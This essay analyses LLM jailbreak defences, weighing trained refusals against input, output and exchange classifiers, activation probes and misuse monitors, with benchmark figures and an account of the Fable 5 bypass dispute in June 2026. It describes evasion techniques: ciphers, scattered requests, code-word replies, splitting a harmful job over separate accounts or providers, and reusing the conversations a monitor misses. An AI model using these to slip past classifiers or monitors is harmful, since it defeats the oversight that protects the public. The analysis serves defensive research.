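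They conclude that judgment has to be part of the same system as intelligence, which seems to favour refusals over filters. I think that goes further than the proof. A model that has decoded a request can refuse it, but the model in the proof obeys, and Zhang and colleagues' results show that real models don't refuse reliably under every disguise. The theorem also doesn't estimate how much effort a bypass takes, and a filter that is incomplete in principle can still take an expert weeks to get past.

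### Scattered pieces and innocent names

When Anthropic tested its first classifiers further, it found weaknesses that had little to do with ciphers. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker spreads a harmful request across a longer harmless text, such as a codebase, and gets the model to put it back together. No single piece looks harmful to the input classifier. In an output-obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, for example by using the names of food flavourings for dangerous chemicals. The old output classifier checked only the reply, so it couldn't detect what the names stood for.

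A small classifier can read every word of such texts but misses the connection between them. The main model has to make that connection to answer, so it has all the information it needs to refuse. In the successful attacks it answered anyway, which fits Wei and colleagues' explanation that safety training covers too few kinds of input.

An exchange classifier reads the prompt along with the reply, and the prompt usually explains the code words. Cunningham and colleagues also found that reconstruction attacks often become detectable once the reply begins, because the model reassembles the pieces in ways that resemble the ciphers input classifiers learn to block. In the bounties, the exchange classifier had about half as many serious bypasses per query as the separate classifiers.

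Some of that improvement may have come from using a larger model. Anthropic trained the exchange classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5, which is larger than the old output classifier, and the new arrangement used 50% more computing power. The larger model would probably have caught more harmful replies even without the prompt, so the comparison can't separate the effect of context from the effect of a better model. Many of the disguises that Cunningham and colleagues describe, including standard encodings, can be understood without the prompt, so a better model alone could have caught those.

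Probes can get around the decoding problem with less compute. A probe doesn't need to decode the request because it reads activations from the model that is doing the decoding. According to Anthropic, a suspicious request can produce recognisable patterns in those activations before the model starts to answer. On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, a probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of the attacks, almost matching a separate classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, these attacks came from a fixed collection, and nobody had designed them to fool that probe.

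### What a disguise costs the attacker

A model that has to decode a question and encode its answer has less capacity left for the question. Cunningham and colleagues used two attacks that each scattered the request and disguised the reply. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other cut it to 49%.

The loss is larger than it looks, because the questions have four options and guessing would get 25%. If the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, a score of $s$ means that it knew a share

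$$k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

of the answers. That gives 66% without an attack, and 10% and 32% with the two attacks. Under the more damaging one, Opus 4 had lost about six-sevenths of its knowledge for practical purposes. Someone trying to make a weapon would get instructions that were mostly wrong and might not be able to tell which parts to trust.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, compared eight kinds of jailbreak. It is hard to check whether instructions for a weapon are correct, so the team used school mathematics and multiple-choice biology, where they knew the answers. They made models refuse these subjects, through standing instructions or extra training, and then jailbroke them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to involve things like bombs, which set off the model's own refusals. A second version with unicorns and magic potions served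 as a control, in case the strange wording alone confused the model. The tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that disappears among the questions it does answer:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

The table applies the same formula to the results from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Model | Attack | Test | Share of accuracy lost |
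|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 models | Another model keeps rewriting the request | School maths | Up to 92% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Scattered request and disguised reply, worse case | GPQA Diamond | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Scattered request and disguised reply, milder case | GPQA Diamond | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Worst of several attacks | Reworded school maths | Up to 26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Many examples of compliance before the request | School maths and biology | Little |
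| GPT-5.6 | Best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's search | CyberGym | Under 1% |

The attacks that changed the request most tended to reduce accuracy most, and those that only added material around it reduced accuracy least. Part of the loss may therefore come from damage to the question. If a rewriting model drops a number from a maths problem, even a perfect solver would fail. In one version, Nikolić and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the rewriting model not to change the question.

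There was no clear link between how often an attack worked and how much it reduced the model's accuracy. Two attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer over 99% of the time, while the attack with many examples reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy only a little but worked less than 20% of the time on the biology questions. The loss of accuracy wasn't smaller for larger models or greater for harder maths problems.

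The jailbreak tax helps defenders somewhat, because disguises that get past a text classifier tend to distort the request or the reply, which makes the model's answers worse. But the GPT-5.6 jailbreak made answers almost no worse, and Cunningham and colleagues see the difference between their own two attacks as a sign that attackers could find one that degrades answers less.

### What changes in an agent

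An answer in code words is useful in a chat because a person can translate it later. But to copy a database, an agent has to issue a command with a real address and a real instruction, so a check just before the harness runs the command covers something close to the actual action. This removes much of the room for output obfuscation, but not all of it, since programs can hide their purpose and still run, as malware writers have shown for decades.

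An agent that can run code may be able to decode ciphertext that the model couldn't decode unaided, which enlarges $M$. But the decoded text comes back through the harness as a tool result, so a classifier that reads tool results receives it in plain language.

A small loss of ability can also ruin a long task. If an agent has to get 50 steps right and has a 99% chance of success on each, it finishes 61% of the time. If a disguise lowers that chance to 95%, the agent finishes 8% of the time. Real agents can notice mistakes and try again, so the damage would usually be smaller. Nikolić and colleagues point out that AgentHarm found little loss of ability in jailbroken agents, though with only one kind of jailbreak.

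The input side favours the attacker because an agent may read whole codebases and long documents, which offer far more places to scatter a request than a chat message does. *GuardNet* (2026) cites research in which a small guard that inspected short stretches of text missed every attack spread across a long input. Better classifiers have also had limited testing against such attacks. Cunningham and colleagues cut the exchanges in their probe comparison to 20,000 tokens, which is shorter than the single Wikipedia page that Kumar and colleagues used to lengthen their chat requests.

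Guards made for chat can fail on agents even when nothing is disguised. *StepGuard* (2026) tested several on records of complete agent runs. Qwen3Guard-8B had an average F1 score of 19% and Llama Guard 3 had 16%, compared with 84% for the general-purpose model GPT-5.4. *BraveGuard* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard detected almost none of the harmful runs by agents that operate a computer. After retraining on such runs, it scored around 90%, so most of the failure evidently came from unfamiliar material and not from the guard's size. Refusals had the same problem in 2024, when models that declined a request in chat carried it out in a browser.

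### Harmful jobs in harmless steps

When an attacker splits a harmful job into subtasks, every message is in plain language and every request could come from an honest user, so a classifier that judges one message at a time may have no good reason to block any of them. Within a single conversation, the main model has the earlier steps in its context and could use them to detect the overall goal. A monitor can do the same if the harness gives it the full record.

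Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much it helps to see the whole record. They used 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks, each already split into three to thirteen requests, and had a language model play the agent and simulate its tools. In one run, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, decides to send it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68.

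An alarm at message 1 of that run would be a guess, and an alarm at message 71 would come too late. Pramod and colleagues therefore define a window $W$ that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. If $t^*$ is the message at which the monitor first raises an alarm, a good monitor maximises

$$P(t^* \in W \mid \text{harmful run})$$

while raising alarms on no more than 10% of harmless runs. The table gives results for one model, Gemma 4 26B, in four monitoring roles.

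| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful runs caught | Caught inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, for its overall intent | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages quoted from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

Monitoring one message at a time missed 22% of runs, while monitoring the whole conversation missed between 4% and 7%. Catching 78% of runs from single messages is surprisingly good. Many of the subtasks must have looked suspicious by themselves, so a more careful attacker could probably avoid detection more often.

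Most of the mistimed alarms came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early alarm still stops the attack, but a monitor that reacts to preparation will also stop people preparing something legitimate. The timing figures are also somewhat inflated, because the team chose each alarm threshold using the same runs it scored. With thresholds fixed in advance, the monitors' timing scores fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

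A false positive rate of 10% is a hundred times the rate that Cunningham and colleagues allowed on WildChat. If one run in a thousand were harmful, and a monitor caught 96% of harmful runs with a 10% false positive rate, about one in a hundred of its alarms would be correct. A provider could use such a monitor to choose which runs to inspect more closely, but not to decide which ones to block.

Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that were just given more of the history missed it, and only one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it. The monitor that judged overall intent also did no better than chance when the harmful instruction came from a tool result instead of the user. Monitors that judged the agent's actions handled both cases well.

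These results don't compare monitors with refusals directly, because the agent complied in every harmful run. The team also made copies of these runs, changed so that the agent refuses at its first harmful step. Most monitors that judged actions still raised an alarm on 28% to 48% of those copies. The main test also didn't include an attacker who adapts to the monitor.

An attacker can also spread the subtasks over separate conversations, accounts or providers. Neither the model nor a monitor that follows a single conversation then has access to the earlier steps. A later review that links the accounts might still find the pattern if they all belong to one provider, but if the subtasks are spread over several, the providers would have to share their records.

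## When one layer is switched off, how much does the other stop?

A tester can compare the two layers directly by running the same attacks with and without the classifiers. The run without classifiers shows what trained refusals stop by themselves, and the difference between the runs shows what the classifiers add. OpenAI has published one such comparison for an agent, and Anthropic has published two for a chatbot. In all three, the classifiers stopped most of the attacks that got past the refusals.

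### A hacking benchmark with blocking on and off

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, where an agent has to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. It applied the best universal jailbreak from its automated search and counted how many tasks the model solved. An attack has to keep working across hundreds of tool calls to succeed.

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
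| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking on, before repairs | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking on, after repairs | 0% |

With blocking off, the model's refusals stopped almost nothing, and the jailbreak barely affected its skill. Turning blocking on cut the success rate from 83% to 10%, an 88% reduction.

The model solved 83.6% of the tasks without a jailbreak, so this doesn't show that the refusals were easy to beat. Either the model rarely refused this kind of work, or OpenAI measured the baseline on a version that doesn't refuse. The first explanation is quite plausible, because OpenAI's policy allows a lot of security work that has both defensive and harmful uses, and the company uses its monitor to restrict some of this work "beyond the refusal behaviors trained into our models". One example is large-scale vulnerability research by agents whose users are outside its vetted-access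 programme. CyberGym may therefore consist largely of tasks that OpenAI left to the classifiers. The result is good evidence that classifiers can stop a capable, willing agent, but weak evidence of how hard it is to bypass refusals on tasks the model was trained to decline.

The 0% also needs some caution because OpenAI aimed the repairs at this particular attack and doesn't say which layer it changed or how many tasks it ran. With 100 tasks, for example, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. The UK AI Security Institute still found other universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing.

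CyberGym also counts only finished tasks. If a classifier stops a run at call 150, the attacker scores nothing. In a real intrusion, an attacker who had copied a password file at call 60 would still have it.

### Why long tasks help a classifier

A classifier can be poor at catching single tool calls and still stop most long tasks. Suppose an agent makes 200 calls, the classifier has an independent 1% chance of catching each one, and a single catch ends the run. The share of runs that finish is

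$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

This classifier stops 87% of runs even though it misses 99% of calls. The CyberGym result is similar, with about 12% of the jailbreak's successes surviving blocking, which corresponds to a catch rate of just over 1% per call over 200 calls. False alarms add up in the same way. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless call in 1,000, it would interrupt 18% of legitimate 200-call runs.

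Refusals could benefit from long tasks too, because the model can decline at any step. On CyberGym this made no visible difference.

However, real calls are not independent, because the jailbreak usually stays in the context. If it makes one malicious command look like authorised testing, it will probably do the same for the next. In its draft severity scale for jailbreaks, Anthropic makes the related point that a technique that works on many kinds of task is more likely to cover every step of a multi-step attack.

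Tasks also differ in how suspicious they look. Suppose the classifier catches none of the calls in one task in ten, and 5% of the calls in the others. About 10% of 200-call runs would finish, so this explanation fits the CyberGym result about as well as independent calls do. If the length doubled to 400 calls, the share that finish would fall from 13% to 2% with independent calls, but would stay at 10% if a tenth of tasks never look suspicious. An attacker who learned to recognise those tasks could then succeed nearly every time. OpenAI doesn't break down its result by length, so we can't tell which explanation is more accurate.

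The arithmetic also depends on whether the attacker can retry after the classifier catches a call. If the attacker can resume from the last successful call, and each attempt still has a 99% chance of getting through, a 200-call run takes only about 202 calls on average. A classifier with a low catch rate therefore does little to stop the run unless the provider ends the task or acts against the account.

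Sharma and colleagues made a similar calculation for a person following a model's instructions through a long scientific process. They assumed that each step succeeds 95% of the time with fully detailed instructions and 50% of the time with half the detail. From their best bounty hunter's results, they estimated that an attacker on the guarded system would get full detail for 60% of steps and half the detail for the rest. The average chance of success per step is then

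$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.50 = 0.77$$

Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from 7.7% with an unguarded model to about 0.0002% with safeguards. Sharma and colleagues describe this as a reduction of five orders of magnitude, but call the calculation illustrative. Real steps depend on each other and vary in difficulty, and someone who gets a bad answer can often recover by asking another question. The safeguards in this calculation work by making the instructions worse, whereas on CyberGym they stop the run.

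### Two comparisons from Anthropic

Anthropic's better-known comparison used 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, they included many of the most effective attacks on language models at the time and some designed to get past classifiers. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its trained refusals, and 4.4% of the time when classifiers also screened its input and output.

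Sharma and colleagues also ran a random 10% of the prompts from their first bounty against several versions of the system, including a helpful-only model, which has no refusal training. This smaller comparison separates the layers further. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| System | Bounty prompts | Machine-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Model without refusal training | 16% | About 100%, by selection |
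| Trained refusals only | 14% | 86% |
| Refusals and an input classifier | 2% | Not given |
| Refusals and both classifiers | 0.5% | 4.4% |

The first two rows differ greatly between the two sets of prompts, mostly because of how the team chose the prompts and graded the answers. Bounty hunters had often reworded a question so heavily that even a model that doesn't refuse left out the harmful details. For the machine-written set, the team discarded every prompt that failed on a helpful-only model and graded answers more leniently, requiring only a quarter of the expected topics.

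The two tests give similar results once we count only attacks that work on a model without refusals. Refusals stopped about one in eight of these bounty prompts and one in seven of the machine-written jailbreaks. The classifiers then stopped 96% and 95% of the rest, respectively. Because the published 16% and 14% are rounded, refusals could have stopped between 6% and 18% of these bounty prompts, which is still a small share.

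These results probably make refusals look weaker than they were. Many of the machine-written attacks were included because they were known to beat refusals, so the classifiers had the advantage of coming after the attacks, as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's jailbreak test. Sharma and colleagues reduced this advantage by testing on 5,681 jailbreaks that used transformations missing from the classifiers' data augmentation. The guarded system still blocked about 95% of them. The bounty prompts are fairer in this respect, because the people who wrote them knew how the system worked and were trying to beat both layers.

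Over-blocking could also explain part of the bounty result, since the prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic. But an improved version refused only about 1.7%, and even fewer of the same prompts succeeded against it. Its result is somewhat less impressive because nobody had written those prompts to beat the improved version.

An output classifier can also act too late. Sharma and colleagues cut each blocked reply at the point where the classifier would have stopped it, then checked whether the visible part was already harmful. The visible part was harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of about 10,000 attempts. Stopping a reply partway is usually enough in a chat, but it doesn't undo commands that an agent has already run.

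Cunningham and colleagues cite the same research when they call classifier robustness "the primary determinant of overall system robustness". The figures support this for 2024 Claude models and questions about weapons. It may not hold for models with better refusals, which would leave less for the classifiers to stop.

### What monitor recall measures

OpenAI also tests its monitoring system on a fixed set of high-risk conversations. The result is its recall, the share that the system flags.

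| What the monitor flags | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Model's output | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The cybersecurity column is surprising. If the prompt and output figures come from the same conversations, and the two checks failed independently, both would miss only

$$(1-0.749)(1-0.798) \approx 5\%$$

of them. The system actually missed 19.4%, almost four times as many. Checking the prompt as well as the output raised recall by less than one percentage point, so a conversation that looks acceptable to one check usually looks acceptable to the other. Biology shows a similar pattern, with 5.2% missed instead of the 1.3% that independence would give, although there the prompt check added about five points.

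Recall on OpenAI's test set measures how well the monitor recognises harmful work, not how well it resists attack. OpenAI built the set from borderline or plausibly high-risk cases based on real traffic, conversations its investigators wanted the system to catch, and invented examples of behaviour it hadn't seen in use. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples. But an attacker can choose what to send. Someone who finds one kind of conversation in the missed fifth can keep using it, and the monitor's recall against that attacker is then close to zero.

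Recall can also understate how much a monitor stops. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult examples, so the monitor may catch a larger share of obvious attacks. A long agent task also gives it more chances to catch an attack than a single conversation. This may be why a system with 80.6% recall let only 10% of CyberGym tasks through, and none after the repairs.

A safeguard can also improve in use without improving much on this kind of test. OpenAI says its reasoning monitor performed about as well on the fixed set as the one for GPT-5.5, but it also says the same release blocked ten times as much potentially harmful activity. The extra blocking may have come from the new activation classifiers or a stricter policy.

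Refusals also look much better on fixed test sets than under attack. In OpenAI's ordinary cybersecurity safety test, the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.981 out of 1 on examples from real traffic and 0.998 on invented ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card supplement for an August update, reports 0.999 and 0.982 respectively for the newer version. Yet the July version refused only 59% of the prompts in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak test.

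Academic researchers studying classifiers have found the same problem. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues built an open set of safeguards whose input and output classifiers cut the attack success rate to 0% on one dataset, but an attack designed to get past those safeguards often succeeded.

### Does GPT-6 Astra change the balance?

OpenAI's refusals have improved a lot since the CyberGym test. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it strengthened the system-level safeguards for GPT-5.6, then invested further in the model layer for GPT-6 Astra. Astra refused 91.5% of the same set of cybersecurity jailbreak prompts, close to the 88% of successes that the classifiers removed on CyberGym. Refusals stopped only about one attack in seven in Anthropic's 2025 tests, so they seem to have gained considerably on classifiers against known attacks.

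Whether it has moved against new attacks is much less clear. GPT-5.6 Sol refused more than half of the fixed jailbreak prompts, but its refusals made almost no difference to the best jailbreak from OpenAI's search. This may be partly because Sol would do CyberGym tasks anyway. But OpenAI was also searching for attacks that Sol wouldn't refuse, and a similar search could find attacks that work on Astra.

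Repeating the CyberGym comparison with Astra in place of Sol would settle this. OpenAI's whole-system tests come close. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench with the relaxed safeguards of Daybreak Blue, an access programme for vetted defenders. Under the standard safeguards, the replayed jailbreaks produced no exploits on that benchmark. But the GPT-6 Astra system card gives no result for those jailbreaks with only the classifiers switched off, so either layer could have stopped them.

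The system card also reports a comparison without any attack, in which OpenAI gave both models ordinary security tasks under the standard safeguards and again under Daybreak Blue.

| Share of tasks completed | Standard safeguards | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit creation, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% |
| Exploit creation, GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cybersecurity red-teaming, GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% |
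| Cybersecurity red-teaming, GPT-6 Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The standard safeguards stop most of this work when someone simply asks for it. OpenAI doesn't separate the layers here either, but its monitor enforces the extra limits on such work, so the classifiers probably account for much of the drop. This would also explain why the drop is about as large for Sol as for Astra, despite Astra's stronger refusals. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced requests, so the programme leaves many restrictions in place.

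Astra's near-perfect scores on prompt injection don't help answer this question, because they measure resistance to a different attack, in which planted text hijacks an honest user's agent. OpenAI reports that resistance to these indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. An agent can resist them by sticking to what its user asked for, but when the user is the attacker, the model has to judge whether the task itself is harmful.

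### Classifiers around a model that never refuses

All these comparisons switch off the classifiers and leave the refusals on. The reverse test would put the same classifiers around a model with no refusal training. Neither Sharma and colleagues' results nor OpenAI's CyberGym figures include that condition, but they allow some estimates of the result.

In the bounty sample, refusals reduced the success rate from 16% to 14%, so they stopped about 2% of all attacks. Removing refusals from the full system would leave its success rate at 0.5% if the classifiers caught all of those attacks, and raise it to 2.5% if they caught none. For the machine-written jailbreaks, the same reasoning gives a range of 4.4% to 18.4%. Both ranges assume that any attack that works on a model trained to refuse also works on one that isn't.

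Once the classifiers are on, the effect of adding refusals ranges from nothing to cutting the remaining successful attacks by a factor of four or five, even though refusals looked nearly useless without the classifiers. A weak layer can still be valuable if it stops the attacks that the stronger one misses.

CyberGym comes closer to the missing test. Under the jailbreak, GPT-5.6 Sol behaved almost like a model that never refuses, so the 10% success rate is roughly what the classifiers allowed on their own. The figure is inexact because the classifiers could also read the jailbreak text, which a model without refusals wouldn't need. That text might have made them more or less likely to block the attack.

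Pramod and colleagues also tested their monitors on an agent that always complied, but not against an adaptive attacker. The missing test should be fairly easy to run on a commercial system. Anthropic could have put its classifiers around the helpful-only model it used to select the 10,000 jailbreaks.

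## How fast can each layer be repaired, and what do users pay?

A jailbreak is useful to an attacker only until the provider blocks it. If an attacker spends 30 hours finding one that works for 60 days, they have spent half an hour searching for each day of access. If the provider blocks it after three days, that rises to ten hours.

The lifetime of a jailbreak is the time $D$ until the provider learns of it plus the time $R$ the provider needs to block it. An attacker who takes $S$ days to find a replacement, and starts looking only when the old jailbreak fails, has access for this share of the time:

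$$\frac{D+R}{D+R+S}$$

If $S$ is four days, an attacker has access 82% of the time when each jailbreak lasts 18 days, and 20% of the time when each lasts one day. An attacker who stockpiles several jailbreaks can have access more of the time.

A fast repair achieves little if $D$ is long, so providers also try to hear about jailbreaks sooner. Anthropic keeps customer data from Claude Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it has opened a reporting programme on HackerOne, a platform for security researchers. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers need better reporting channels because there are so many jailbreaks to report. Research by one of its authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, all made by combining simple public techniques. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS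 for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt, so the supply of jailbreaks may never run out.

### Retraining a model or a classifier

To repair a refusal, a developer has to change the weights that also hold the model's skill at programming and chemistry. The developer then has to check that the new version hasn't lost any of that skill or started refusing harmless requests, and retrain any probes.

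OpenAI's releases give a rough idea of the pace of retraining. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, about a month after launch, and the big improvement in refusals came with GPT-6 Astra in September. Retraining can also make some results worse. On OpenAI's ordinary cybersecurity test, the August version did better than the original on examples from real traffic but worse on invented ones. The changes are small and could partly be noise, but developers have to check for such side effects after every update.

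A text classifier is easier to change because the model it protects stays the same. The developer rewrites the rules that define forbidden content, generates new training examples, retrains the classifier and tests it. One classifier can also protect several models, as Anthropic's did for Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. In an emergency, the developer can lower the blocking threshold without retraining, though this also blocks more harmless requests.

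### Three weeks in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with heavy safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Soon after the launch, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he published screenshots with information on subjects such as cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that he had only bypassed the model's conversational refusals, which has long been possible with nearly all language models, and that its separate classifiers were still working. It added that some of the outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information that was already public.

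In this reply, Anthropic treated the failure of trained refusals within days of a major launch as unremarkable and based its defence on the classifiers. Outsiders can't easily check that defence, because it relies partly on Anthropic's own review of recent usage.

The second claim was harder to dismiss. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, reported that they had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The report reached the US government, which asked Anthropic to act.

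On Friday, 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that his letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and that Anthropic had taken the models offline by 10 p.m. that day. The order didn't cover American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

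On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported technique. Access to Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) called this a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The controls lasted 18 days, but that is only an upper limit on the time needed to train the classifier, because the same period included negotiations and government testing. Anthropic's choice to repair the classifier still suggests that this was the fastest method available, since the company had a strong reason to move quickly while its best model was off the market.

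### How dangerous was the bypass?

The next day, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, claimed that a trusted partner had broken the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos, Tom's Hardware reported. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls "reluctantly" when he refused. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, officials also accused Anthropic of releasing Fable 5 before the government had set up the clearinghouse meant to review such models, although the review was supposedly voluntary.

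Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, said the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and said other public models could do the same work. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that, in Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

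That is strong evidence that these outputs gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the technique could expose. If a researcher tests a bypass only on code with easy vulnerabilities, the model can find only easy ones, and the same bypass might have exposed harder ones in other code. Anthropic says the technique revealed no capability unique to Mythos, but a government that had to decide within days could reasonably have wanted more proof.

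Officials had other grounds for concern. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, notes that Fable 5's model card reported a jailbreak by the UK AI Security Institute. The Institute's testers needed hours to develop it for single replies and days to extend it to multi-turn agent tasks. Even so, the order was a blunt response. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and an official told Axios that the administration didn't consider other companies' models national security threats (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). If weaker models can do the same thing without a jailbreak, removing Fable 5 doesn't stop anyone from doing it.

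Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security and a member of a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 declined to look for security problems but agreed to ordinary repair work, and the researchers needed several manual steps to turn its output into test scripts. She argued that defenders do this every day, so a model that refused to do it would be worse at fixing software. More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

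Moussouris also predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and the company says the rest produce too little detail to help an attacker. But Anthropic admits that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as Moussouris had expected, though it doesn't say how many more. The 99% figure also doesn't measure how well the classifier handles new variations on the technique, which an adaptive attacker would try next.

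### What a safety margin buys

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, and the margin falls mostly in the third.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block, until Anthropic can verify who is asking |
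| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some false positives |

A simple model shows why a provider would block requests that it believes are harmless. Suppose the classifier gives every request a danger score, and truly harmful requests score $h$ or more. The provider sets the blocking threshold lower, at $b$. A disguise that reduces a request's apparent danger by $j$ gets a harmful request past the classifier only if

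$$j > h - b$$

The difference $h-b$ is the safety margin. A weaker disguise only unblocks requests within the margin, which were probably harmless. Anthropic thinks every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, was of this minor kind. The margin also means a provider doesn't have to rush out a fix for a jailbreak that unblocks only harmless requests.

The margin works best against disguises that make a request look slightly safer. If a classifier can't decode a cipher, the score may fall to nearly zero, and no tolerable margin would be wide enough to catch the request.

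The classifier also flags every harmless request that scores between $b$ and $h$. Anthropic acknowledged on the day of the suspension that many users had complained about overly broad safeguards. A Resilient Cyber writer was looking for literature on jailbreaks when the classifier fired and sent the conversation to the weaker Opus 4.8. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris cites a question about bee flatulence that set off the filter for biological weapons.

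She argues that these blocks hurt defenders more than attackers, who can use open-weight and foreign models instead. She is probably right about flaws that those models can find, since the blocks delay honest users without hindering attackers. The argument is weaker for vulnerabilities that only Mythos-level models can find, because attackers have no substitute. Anthropic says it aims to block only the search for those vulnerabilities, but the margin has to cover some easier ones too.

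### Narrowing a classifier takes time too

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It says it would otherwise have had to delay the model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. On 7 August, 59 days after the launch, it announced a narrower classifier that sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a revision of the biology classifier that took several weeks. The team rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe in detail which harmless uses are exempt, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. Users can now get help with lab results, symptoms and coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so professional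 biologists gained little.

Anthropic doesn't say what share of biology requests the classifier blocked before or after the change. If it had blocked all of them before, an 85% reduction would leave 15 in 100 blocked. Anthropic also gives no bypass rate for the new version, so we can't tell whether the narrower classifier is easier to bypass.

A provider can therefore tighten a classifier quickly, but loosening it safely takes longer because the classifier has to learn finer distinctions. Under pressure, a provider will tend to block too much at first and correct it weeks later, and until then some of its users' harmless requests will be blocked.

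### Running costs and false refusals

Classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have become much cheaper since Anthropic's first version. Anthropic gives these figures for two generations.

| System | Extra computing power | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 23.7% | 0.38% more than without classifiers |
| Probe and exchange classifier | About 1% | 0.05% |

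For a million harmless requests, that is a drop from about 3,800 wrongful refusals to 500, with the second figure based on a month of live traffic. The saving in computing power also helps security, because a provider that uses only 1% of its computing power on classifiers can run them on everything.

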